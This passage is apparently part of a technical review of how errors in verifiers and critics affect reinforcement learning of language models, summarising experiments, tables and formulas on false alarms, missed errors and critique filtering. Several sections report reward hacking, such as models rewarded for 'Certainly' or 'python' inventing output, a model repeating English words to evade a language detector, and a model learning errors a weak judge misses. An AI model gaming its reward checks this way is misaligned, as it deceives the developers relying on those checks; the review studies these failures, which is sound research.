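| False alarms (a) | Missed errors (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
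| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The gains shrink roughly in line with 1 − a − b. In the last row, verdicts only slightly worse than coin flips destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. However, training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment confirms that noisy rewards slow learning but doesn't show that the slower runs would have caught up.

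A critic with low average error rates can still be worse than chance on particular questions. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which a majority vote decides the rewards for 32 answers. Eighteen share the same wrong answer, ten are correct and four are wrong in other ways. The vote rewards the eighteen, so it rejects all ten correct answers (a = 100%) and accepts 18 of the 22 wrong ones (b = 82%). GRPO then gives each of the eighteen a score of +0.88 and each correct answer −1.13. Training on these scores makes the shared wrong answer more common, and so more likely to win the next vote.

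### When the critic always condemns a method or style

When a critic's errors are systematic, training can make the model worse even if a + b is well below 1. Suppose a model solves problems of some type by a short method 20% of the time and a long method the rest of the time. The short method gives the right answer 90% of the time and the long one 60%, so overall accuracy is 66%. A critic marks every solution that uses the short method as wrong and judges all others perfectly. Its false-alarm rate is 0.18/0.66, or 27%, and it misses no errors. But the short method never earns a reward, so the model learns to avoid it, and its accuracy falls to 60% unless it gets better at the long method. Accurate verdicts would have moved the model towards the short method and an accuracy of 90%.

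Egashira and colleagues tested milder cases, in which the model could avoid the false alarms without giving up anything useful. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built specific errors into the program that judged the answers. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% of the problems correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2%.

| Error in the verdicts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
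|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Condemns half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Condemns correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Condemns correct answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
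| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting answers that contained the formula marker did almost no lasting harm, because both models could stop using it. In a more extreme test, the program rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified its answers as English. The researchers' definition counts both runs as "delayed" learning, but a developer who wanted readable English answers would no longer get them.

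Wrong rejections by real answer checkers follow patterns too. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used program that compares a model's final answer with an answer key. Of 226,000 answers that the program had marked wrong, two language models classified 38.5% as right, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. (The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate a.) The program often failed when an answer contained ordinary words, unusual formatting or a different notation from the key.

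They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions. On average, the program wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts. Early in training, it found no correct attempt for about 50% of questions, compared with 35% for the language models. So for about 15% of questions, the model being trained had succeeded at least once but learned nothing from it, as in the first row of the table of eight answers.

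Xu and colleagues also trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck answers the program rejected. With TinyV added, Qwen2.5-7B's average over four test sets rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 57.2% to 60.0%. Most of the gain came from one set, which the researchers had built from answers that are hard to check. The two models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points on that set, but their averages on the other three rose by only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The program was also known to fail on the training questions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of questions.

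### When the critic approves a recognisable kind of wrong answer

Training does not discourage a model from making an error that is consistently missed, because the error earns a reward. When the program accepted answers within 10% of the true value, b rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned full reward, the scores within each group were all zero, and learning stopped.

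A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened its answer with the word and then mostly reasoned as usual, while one rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and invented the output. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers and measured whether answers containing each phrase were better or worse than average before training. "To the result" tended to appear in good answers, and rewarding it left the model at 68% accuracy. "Reason step by" was about as common but tended to appear in bad answers, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%. "Let me verify" also appeared in worse-than-average answers but was rarer. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy.

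The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained models will perform. In another test, the researchers narrowed the range of wrong answers the program accepted to those on one side of the true value. The program made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

In a less artificial test, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems. They based the rewards on a language model judge's predictions of whether each program would pass its unit tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score on new problems peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the researchers ran the tests instead. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards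 from the judge kept rising.

Both judges approved over 90% of the results that deserved approval, so frequent false alarms don't explain the weaker judge's failure. Rewards rose while real performance fell, as one would expect if the model was learning to produce errors that the judge missed. But Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and didn't identify any particular trick, so this is only a plausible explanation.

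### Why studies disagree about tolerance

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the idea that reinforcement learning copes well with errors in its training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and replaced the answer keys with wrong answers that the model had produced. When every key was wrong, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0% lower than with correct keys, and about the same as when they rewarded only the format of the answer. An earlier study had reported a loss of less than 5% with the same kind of data, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of that study's "wrong" keys were correct.

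*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) introduces similar errors by replacing correct answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and reports more tolerance to them. The table shows these results alongside those on code.

| Study | Models and task | Errors | Effect on accuracy or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Each verdict flips independently | At a = 10% and b = 20%, 2.2 points lower |
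| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, basic Python | All verdicts on a question flip together | Within 1 point up to 20% flipped, 2 points lower at 30% |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen and Llama; maths, science, graph problems | Wrong keys, from the model's common mistakes | Mostly small up to 30%; Qwen tolerates 70% in maths and science; Llama, and Qwen on graphs, degrade at 50% |
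| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Wrong keys, from the model's own mistakes | 1.5% lower at 10% wrong, 9.8% at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, database queries | Human mistakes in 62% of keys | 5.7% to 12.1% lower |

Part of the disagreement comes from the type of error. Plesner and colleagues mostly flipped all 16 verdicts on a question at once, which turns every score into its negative. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average score is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as p is below 50%. Flipping a whole group also leaves an all-correct group with equal rewards, so the spurious −2.65 never arises. When they instead corrupted individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. This comparison is based on only two runs, but a critic's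 errors are more like individual corruption.

A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model can produce it. Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as wrong keys, and the model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct keys.

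In Zhu and Kang's experiment, training with random numbers as keys left the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before, although by the same logic they should do little, since the model would hardly ever match them. One possible explanation is that an accidental match affects training strongly, because a single rewarded answer in their groups of 16 scores +3.87.

The base model and the task also matter, as the results for Qwen and Llama show. Researchers differ on what counts as tolerance. Zhu and Kang treat a 1.5% loss when 10% of keys are wrong as evidence that no level is safe, while others would call such a model robust. Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of less than 1 point at 20%, but their confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

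Developers who know the error rates a and b can try to correct the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both rates from a small calibration set, assuming that a + b is below 1 and that errors are random. Rescaling all rewards by the same formula has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so a correction has to be applied elsewhere in the calculation. Zhu and Kang tested a related method and gave it the true error rates. With half of the keys wrong, it brought no consistent improvement, presumably because wrong keys aren't random errors.

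### Are false alarms less harmful than missed errors?

In GRPO, a false alarm that withholds a reward from a correct answer gives that answer a negative score, so training pushes the model away from it. The usual argument for worrying more about missed errors understates this harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes that argument on the grounds that missed errors teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false alarms only withhold a reward.

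When a critic's mistakes are systematic, missed errors still seem more harmful than false alarms. In the arithmetic experiments, missed errors lowered the two models' scores by between 16 and 92 points, while false alarms based on format lowered them by at most 9. This comparison somewhat understates the harm false alarms can do, because the models could easily avoid these ones, and a critic that rejected the best available method would do more damage.

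Results differ on which kind of random error does more harm. In the Python experiment, with the same gap of 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems under false alarms alone and 14.6% under missed errors alone. False alarms did more harm to OLMo3-7B on arithmetic, where marking half of correct answers wrong lowered its score by 13.5 points and marking half of wrong answers correct lowered it by 6.1. For Qwen3-1.7B, missed errors did slightly more harm.

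The equation above suggests one reason for the difference. If two critics have a and b swapped, the factor 1 − a − b is the same, but the standard deviation σ is not. For a model that is right 13% of the time, σ is 0.19 with 70% false alarms and 0.44 with 70% missed errors, so the model should learn more than twice as fast from the critic with false alarms. For a model that is right 87% of the time, the two values of σ swap, and it should learn faster from the critic that misses errors. Missed errors do more harm when most answers are wrong, because many wrong answers are then rewarded alongside the few correct ones. False alarms do more harm when most answers are right, because they then far outnumber the genuine errors.

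This fits the Python model, which never got above 21%, and OLMo, which spent much of its training above 50%, but not Qwen3-1.7B. Rad and colleagues read the Python result as support for their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, that the remaining errors eventually disappear faster when a critic raises no false alarms.

Plesner and colleagues varied a and b separately, but their experiment can't settle the question. They applied each type of error to a whole group at once, so swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, apart from a small effect of formatting penalties.

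### From bare verdicts to written critiques

Nearly all of this evidence concerns verdicts without written critiques. Researchers flipped the output of a test suite, built a flaw into a checking program or altered an answer key. The language-model judges in the Python experiment also returned only "true" or "false" for each test. The debate study used written critiques. Where these helped, they cut the judge's wrongful approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, but the researchers measured only the accuracy of the resulting labels and didn't train a model on them.

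The results should carry over to written critiques insofar as their verdicts have the same errors, because the reward depends only on the verdict. All 11 critics that Kong and colleagues evaluated on hard proofs would pass the test for random errors. The gap 1 − a − b is 0.52 for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.8, so by that test, rewards from either critic would improve a proof-writing model, though slowly.

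But these critics' errors are not random. A model rewarded by GPT-5.5's verdicts could avoid many of the overly strict rejections by writing out routine steps, though this would make its proofs longer. If the flaws that Claude Opus 4.8 overlooks have something in common, a model rewarded by its verdicts could learn to produce those flaws.

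## Which wrong critiques can be caught when the correct answer is known?

An answer key catches nearly every critique that misjudges whether a solution is correct, provided the key is right. It helps much less against misleading explanations, because it contains the correct answer but not the reason a particular solution is wrong. Developers therefore combine the key with other checks, which differ in the resources they require and the errors they miss.

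### Comparing the verdict with the key

The easiest check is to grade the solution against the answer key and discard the critique if its verdict disagrees with the grade. This removes false alarms and missed errors, but not critiques that correctly label a solution wrong and give an invented reason.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that keeping only critiques with correct verdicts can still leave many poor ones. They had a 32-billion-parameter model criticise solutions to maths problems, and kept about 10,000 critiques that reached the correct verdict, followed the instructions and didn't give away the solution. Training Qwen2.5-14B to imitate these critiques raised the accuracy of its verdicts on AIME 2025 competition problems from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model revised its answers using the trained model's critiques, its accuracy only rose from 14.4%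 to 15.0%. The researchers found that many correct verdicts rested on flawed or superficial reasoning, and that the advice was often too vague to act on.

The 80.6% is also lower than the 85.6% a critic would have scored by calling every solution wrong, if 14.4% of the tested solutions were correct. A better-trained critic later raised the same reviser's accuracy to 21.2%, so the problems weren't simply too hard for that model.

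Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used a similar check, mostly with people's choices between two replies to the same prompt in place of an answer key. They were training a reward model, which scores replies so that reinforcement learning can favour the ones people prefer. Llama-3.1-70B wrote ten critiques of each reply and gave a score from 1 to 10 with each critique. The researchers kept a pair only if the preferred reply had the higher average score.

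This filter removes whole pairs, so individual bad critiques can remain. If the preferred reply averages 7 and the other averages 5, both sets of critiques stay, including one that gave the preferred reply a 2. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second step where the model either summarised its critiques or rated them and kept the best two.

On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies, the best version scored 90.5%. A standard reward model trained on the same pairs scored 86.4%, and an earlier method that uses critiques without this filtering scored 87.6%. Because these methods also differ in other ways, an experiment that removed only the filter is more informative. Accuracy fell, particularly on the harder chat questions, though Yu and colleagues show this in a chart without exact figures. This doesn't prove that bad critiques caused the loss, because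 the filter also removes pairs in which the human preference was doubtful.

### Showing the critic a correct solution

A critic that sees a correct solution before it writes should make fewer mistakes. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* with SCRIT, a method in which Qwen2.5-72B learns from its own critiques. Seven other models attempted a large set of maths problems, and the researchers kept the problems with at least one correct and one wrong solution. To critique each solution, Qwen first read a different, correct solution to the same problem as a reference and noted its main ideas and likely pitfalls. It then checked the solution under review step by step up to the first error, gave a verdict and wrote a corrected solution. During training, the model learned to write the critique and correction without seeing the reference.

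The researchers compared this with critiques written without a reference. The table shows how often the trained model reached a correct answer after critiquing and correcting a solution, and its F1 score for finding the first wrong step.

| Training critiques | Correct after correction | Finding the error (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Without a reference, 170,000 examples | 55.1 | 38.7 |
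| With a reference, 170,000 examples | 58.3 | 45.1 |
| With a reference, 10,000 examples | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| The same, without self-validation | 56.0 | 37.2 |

Without a reference, the critic tended to approve whatever it read. A reference made that less likely, but the critic sometimes approved every intermediate step, noticed that the final answer differed from the reference, and declared the last step wrong. In those cases it correctly rejected the solution but blamed the wrong step.

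SCRIT's self-validation step is meant to remove wrong critiques. Qwen checks the corrected solution as if it were new, without a reference, and SCRIT keeps the critique only if Qwen finds no error. In one published case, the critic had the reference but still overlooked the first error in a solution to a trigonometry problem. Its correction led to a conflicting answer, and self-validation rejected the critique.

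Removing this filter lowered the correction score by 0.8 points and the error-finding score by 3.0 (last two rows of the table), which left the model slightly worse at finding errors than before training. But the filter depends on Qwen's own judgment and doesn't compare the correction with the key. It can therefore keep a critique with a false correction that Qwen accepts, or discard a good critique because Qwen fails to follow its correction.

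Planting an error in a solution is another way to know what is wrong with it. The researchers had Qwen insert a mistake into a correct solution and then criticise the result. After training on 170,000 such critiques, the model's correction score was 49.0, lower than before training. The planted mistakes were mostly simple arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables, unlike the errors models make on hard problems.

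A critic can also receive less than a full solution. In *Double-Checker* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues told the critic whether each answer was right before it wrote its critique, and gave it different instructions for right and wrong answers. This nearly guarantees a correct verdict, but the critic may invent a reason to support it. Similarly, when Rahman and colleagues' teacher model had only the final answer, it tended to judge each step by how the solution ended. A worked solution at least gives the critic something to compare the steps with.

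### Testing whether the critique leads to a correct revision

A critique can give the right verdict on a solution, and even identify the faulty step, but still be misleading. In a problem about handshakes, a critic in the SCRIT experiments named the same faulty step as the human experts, but its correction gave 22 handshakes when the answer was 12. Checking only the verdict would have kept this critique. A developer can often catch critiques like this one by giving them to a reviser and comparing the revised answer with the correct one.

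The revision test also has a large gap. If a critic calls a correct solution wrong and the reviser ignores the critique, the final answer is still correct, so the test doesn't catch the mistaken critique.

Suppose a critic judges 1,000 solutions, half of them correct, with a at 10% and b at 20%. It correctly identifies 400 solutions as wrong, giving sound reasons for 300 and misleading reasons for 100. Suppose the reviser fixes 40% of the solutions with sound critiques and 10% of those with misleading ones. It also changes the correct answer in 30% of the false alarms, and it keeps every answer the critic approved. The table shows how many critiques each check would keep.

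| Critique | Before filtering | Verdict matches key | Revised answer is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right approval | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| False alarm | 50 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Missed error | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right condemnation, sound reason | 300 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Right condemnation, misleading reason | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The revision test removes all the missed errors and most of the misleading explanations. However, among critiques that call a solution wrong, it raises the share of false alarms from 11% (50 of 450) to 21% (35 of 165). The share rises because a false alarm passes if the reviser simply keeps its correct answer, whereas a critique that rightly calls a solution wrong passes only if the reviser then finds the correct answer. More false alarms pass when the reviser is less likely to change its answer.

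Requiring a correct verdict as well closes this gap. Double-Checker gets much the same effect by telling the critic whether the answer is correct and testing revisions only when the original answer was wrong. But critiques of correct answers then go into the training set without any test of their explanations.

Double-Checker's final training set had 1,730 examples, including some ordinary solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it and allowed up to three rounds of self-criticism scored 66.4% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 57.1% after training on the same problems without critiques. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model trained with critiques scored 44.4% and the other scored 24.2%. Guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%, so some of that gain may come from finishing or formatting answers properly. Xu, Chen and colleagues didn't train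 a version without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

A critique can also pass the revision test by luck. In the chemistry study, fresh attempts with no feedback fixed about 17% of wrong answers, so a useless critique could pass about as often if the reviser solves the problem from scratch. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among 600 critiques that had led to corrected answers. GPT-4o, given the correct solutions, judged that 96.2% of the critiques had the right verdict. In the other 3.8%, the critic had apparently approved a wrong answer and the reviser had corrected it anyway. All 600 critiques were of wrong answers, so the sample could not show how many false alarms pass.

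### A filter for weak critics

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, studied whether a weak model can help a stronger one by criticising its answers. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was also judged relevant and useful as guidance. They added the second condition because a revision may be correct even when the critique was too vague or irrelevant to help.

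First, they tested how much the choice of critique matters. Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, answered each GPQA Diamond question up to 16 times, and a much smaller version criticised each answer. The "best" critique for a question was one that had turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and the "worst" was one that had done the opposite. The researchers then had Phi-4 revise all its answers to that question using the same critique. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one final answer was correct.

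| Critique used | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| Each answer's own | 52.0 | 77.3 | 90.4 |
| The best one for all | 51.5 | 80.3 | 92.4 |
| A random one for all | 52.0 | 72.2 | 87.4 |
| The worst one for all | 51.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |

With 16 attempts, the best critique scored nine points higher than the worst. The worst critique got only one fewer question right, out of 198, than using no critique. The evidence of harm is clearer with four attempts, where the worst critique scored 6.6 points lower than using no critique. With one attempt, there is only one critique to choose from, so the best and worst scores are the same.

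This measure misses many harmful flips. A critique could spoil 15 correct answers out of 16, and the question would still count as solved. The best critique also had an advantage because the researchers had already seen it work on one of the same answers.

Results were different on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions on matters such as length and format. With 16 attempts, the model scored 88.0% even with the worst critique, compared with 77.8% with no critique. A second look at the instructions may be enough to fix many of these replies, regardless of the critique. But the IFEval scores are noisy. With one attempt, the best, random and worst conditions should again have identical scores, yet they ranged from 68.3% to 73.8%.

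The training filter is less strict than the selection of best critiques because it doesn't require the original answer to be wrong. A false alarm about a correct answer therefore passes the answer check if the reviser ignores it, and only the judgment of usefulness can remove it.

Such a false alarm can still do harm because of how the method trains the model. Given a question x, an original answer y and a critique f, training minimises

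Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The model learns to predict each token of its original answer as it would after reading the critique. The correct revision isn't the training target. A false alarm could therefore make the tokens of a correct answer less probable, even though the reviser kept that answer in the test.

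In the training experiment on science questions, a small Qwen model's average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. On IFEval, Phi-4 rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Jin and colleagues didn't train on unfiltered critiques for comparison, so these gains can't be attributed to the filter.

### Comparing revisions by several models

A single revision is a noisy test of a critique, and its result depends on the particular reviser. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 32 revisions for each critique. In its method, MultiCritique, four models, including GPT-4, first criticised the same reply. GPT-4 then judged each criticism separately, discarded or changed the poor ones, and merged what remained into one critique. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the merged critiques.

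For a later stage of reinforcement learning, the researchers paired critiques of the same reply and had GPT-4 judge which was better. Because GPT-4 could be wrong, they had four small models each revise the reply eight times with each critique. They kept a pair for training only if the critique GPT-4 preferred led to better revisions on average. For maths problems, they compared the revised answers with the correct ones. For everything else, a reward model scored the revisions, so only the maths part of this filter relies on known answers.

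Comparing critiques of the same solution can catch false alarms that a simple revision test misses. If a solution is correct and the revisers make it wrong after 30% of false alarms, about 70% of revisions after a false alarm will be correct, compared with nearly all revisions after an approval. With 32 revisions, this difference will usually be clear. The comparison fails if the revisers never make the solution wrong, because the false alarm and the approval then score the same. Using several models as revisers makes this less likely.

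The ablation is the clearest evidence in this literature that filtering affects the quality of explanations. GPT-4 rated the trained model's critiques and the revisions based on them on a scale of 1 to 10, with human-written examples for reference. The last column shows how closely the model's scores for replies matched human scores.

| Stage of training | Critique quality | Revision quality | Agreement with human scores |
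|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.71 | 5.78 | 58.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the filter | 6.07 | 6.33 | 63.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning without the filter | 4.84 | 5.99 | 63.1 |

Without the filter, reinforcement learning made the written critiques worse than they were after imitation, and Lan and colleagues conclude that training had become unstable. The model's scores improved almost as much as with the filter, so someone who measured only those would have missed the decline. The comparison appears to rest on one training run each, and GPT-4 rated critiques from a model that had learned from GPT-4's judgments. Still, the 1.23-point fall in critique quality is large compared with the other differences in the study.

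Merging critiques from several models had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the merged critiques scored 5.17 for critique quality. A model trained on GPT-4's critiques alone scored 5.07, and those trained on critiques from just one of the other three models scored 4.84 to 5.01.

### Rewarding the critic directly

Developers can also use the answer key to reward critics during reinforcement learning, for example when the reviser reaches the correct answer. Xi and colleagues tried this reward with a critic based on Qwen2.5-3B and a reviser that didn't change during training. Harmful flips fell, but repairs hardly increased. Rewarding the change in correctness between the original and revised answers had the same effect. The team then gave a reward of 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a correct answer and 0 for a wrong final answer. This increased repairs but didn't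 effectively reduce harmful flips.

The break-even point for revision suggests why. Let p be the chance that a solution is wrong, r the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer, and d the chance that it makes a correct answer wrong. If the reward is 1 for any correct final answer, condemning the solution raises the expected reward only when p exceeds d/(r + d). That threshold is 67% when r is half of d, so the critic maximizes its reward by accepting many solutions that are probably wrong. Rewarding the change in correctness leaves the threshold the same, because the critic has no influence on whether the first answer was correct. If the reward for keeping a correct answer is only 0.2 and the reward for a repair is still 1, the threshold falls to 0.2d/(r + 0.2d), which is about 17% when r and d are equal.

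A critic can earn any of these rewards without judging the solution correctly. If it calls a correct solution wrong, it still earns the reward when the reviser ignores the critique. Xi and colleagues found that during training, the critic got better at judging one kind of solution, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

To solve this, they trained the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict matches the answer key. In the second, it earns a reward when the revised answer is correct, plus a smaller one for a correct verdict. A penalty also keeps it from drifting far from the first-stage critic. The table shows the effect on the accuracy of the revised answers and of the verdicts on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

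| Critic's training | MATH, revised | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, revised | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | – | 50.0 | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, but nothing in the second stage to protect verdicts | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

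When the second stage rewarded only the revised answer, verdict accuracy on AQuA fell from 68.2% to 61.6%, which undid the gain from the first stage. During the second stage of the full method, harmful flips fell and repairs rose, but the researchers show these rates only as curves.

One of their baselines used the revision test as a filter, repeatedly training a critic on those of its own critiques that led to correct revisions. With Qwen2.5-7B, this critic raised accuracy by 8.3 points on MATH and 4.9 on GSM8K but lowered it by 5.5 on AQuA, from 63.4% to 57.9%. False alarms that passed the filter could explain the drop, though the study doesn't establish the cause. The two-stage critic raised AQuA accuracy by 2.4 points.

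The gains were smaller for stronger solvers. With critiques from a two-stage 7-billion-parameter critic, a model that already solved 84.6% of a set of MATH problems improved by 2.0 percentage points. A 72-billion-parameter model that started at 79.1% improved by 1.2 points.

RefCritic's reward catches false alarms even when the reviser ignores them. The critic gets 1 point if its verdict matches the answer key. If it correctly judges a solution wrong, the reviser tries eight times, and the critic gets a further reward equal to the share of correct revisions. False alarms and missed errors get nothing, whatever the reviser does. A critique with the right verdict but an invented reason still gets the first point, but one that leads to more correct revisions of the same solution gets more.

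To save computing time, the researchers trained the critic for 600 steps on verdicts alone, then for 300 steps with both rewards. They compared it with a critic trained for 900 steps on verdicts alone. The figures are the percentages of Qwen2.5-14B's answers that were correct after one round of revision.

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
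| 900 steps rewarding verdicts | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| 600 steps rewarding verdicts, 300 rewarding both | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The reward for verdicts accounts for most of the improvement, which is surprising because more accurate verdicts brought almost no gain in the imitation experiment. During reinforcement learning, the critiques grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500, so the critic may have learned to check solutions properly in order to judge them correctly. The reward for useful revisions added 1.3 to 2.1 points. With a stronger base model, it added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two sets.

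RefCritic also learned to locate errors without labels for individual steps. On ProcessBench, its two versions had average F1 scores of 68.0 and 77.1. DeepCritic, a smaller critic that Yang and colleagues trained to examine solutions step by step, scored 65.6 in the same comparison. The RefCritic, SCRIT and Double-Checker studies don't report harmful flips, but some of SCRIT's results suggest that some may have occurred. When Qwen criticised its own answers on two of the easier test sets, training lowered its final accuracy from 93.5% to 91.3% on one and from 83.6% to 82.5% on the other.

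### Lucky answers and wrong keys

All the verdict checks assume that a solution with the correct answer is correct. If a solution to Chandra's problem reaches 16 by luck, a verdict check would discard a critique that rightly objects to the reasoning, and the first stage of Critique-RL would reward the critic for approving the solution. Double-Checker would tell the critic that the answer is correct before it writes the critique. The revision test can keep a justified objection, since a reviser that follows it can still reach 16. Adding a verdict check to remove false alarms therefore also removes some justified critiques of solutions that reach the correct answer by luck.

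Answer keys can also be wrong. In Zhu and Kang's experiment on database queries, 62% of them were. A correct solution can then be marked wrong, and a critic that approves it appears to have missed an error.

This problem grows as solvers improve. If a share A of solutions is correct and a share k of keys is wrong, and wrong solutions never happen to match a wrong key, the fraction of apparent errors that are really errors in the key is

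A·k / (A·k + 1 − A).

If 5% of answer keys are wrong and a solver is right half the time, about 5% of its solutions marked wrong are actually correct. For a solver that is right 95% of the time, the share is about 49%. Checking critics' verdicts against the key would discard approvals of these correct solutions and keep critiques that wrongly claim they contain errors.

SCRIT took its answer keys from a maths model and used a reward model to select the ones to trust. When people checked 100 of the keys, about 85 were right. The share of wrong keys in the final training data may be lower, because SCRIT drops a problem if none of the seven models' solutions match its key. However, three of the seven models came from the same family as the model that wrote the keys and may make the same mistakes. If one does, its solution matches the wrong key, and the critic receives that solution as its reference.

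Filters based on correct answers also remove hard problems. In SCRIT, 91.8% of critiques on school-level GSM8K problems passed, but only 27.1% on olympiad problems. RefCritic's training set leaves out problems on which all eight attempts failed or all eight succeeded. Double-Checker discards a critique of a wrong answer if the revision is still wrong, even if the critique was sound and the reviser couldn't solve the problem.

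Losing hard problems from the training data may not lower test scores. The trained critic's F1 for finding errors was 42.3 when the SCRIT researchers chose 10,000 training examples from problems on which the seven models mostly agreed, and 38.1 when they chose problems with many different answers. They suggest that the model writes better critiques of easier problems.

A revision filter also changes the balance between approvals and condemnations. In the invented example above, it keeps every right approval but fewer than a third of the right condemnations. Half of the original solutions were wrong, but the filtered data contains 450 approvals and only 165 condemnations, so a critic trained on it could become too lenient. SCRIT avoids this imbalance by restoring equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions after filtering.

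## How can critiques be checked when nobody knows the answer?

Without an answer key, developers can still check whether the faults a critique lists exist and whether they justify its verdict. This kind of meta-verification can expose false alarms and misleading explanations. It does little to catch missed errors, because a critique that wrongly approves a solution lists no faults to check.

### Rewarding true reasons

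Shao and colleagues encountered invented faults while training DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's model for writing and checking proofs. At first, their critic's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score for a proof and s was the mathematicians' score: 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 1 (complete and rigorous). This reward doesn't depend on whether the reported faults exist.

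Their remedy had four steps:

1. They trained a first critic on scores alone.
2. Mathematicians rated its analyses. An analysis got 0 if every fault it named was false, 0.5 if only some were false or if its wording or score was off, and 1 otherwise.
3. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce these ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, lists what is wrong with the analysis, and rates it.
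4. They trained the critic with the reward R_format × R_score × R_meta. R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout, R_score is the reward described above, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

The table shows what different critiques earn if the layout is right and the meta-verifier applies the mathematicians' rules perfectly.

| Proof deserves | Critique | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
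|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives 0, names a real fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Gives 0, names a real fault and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
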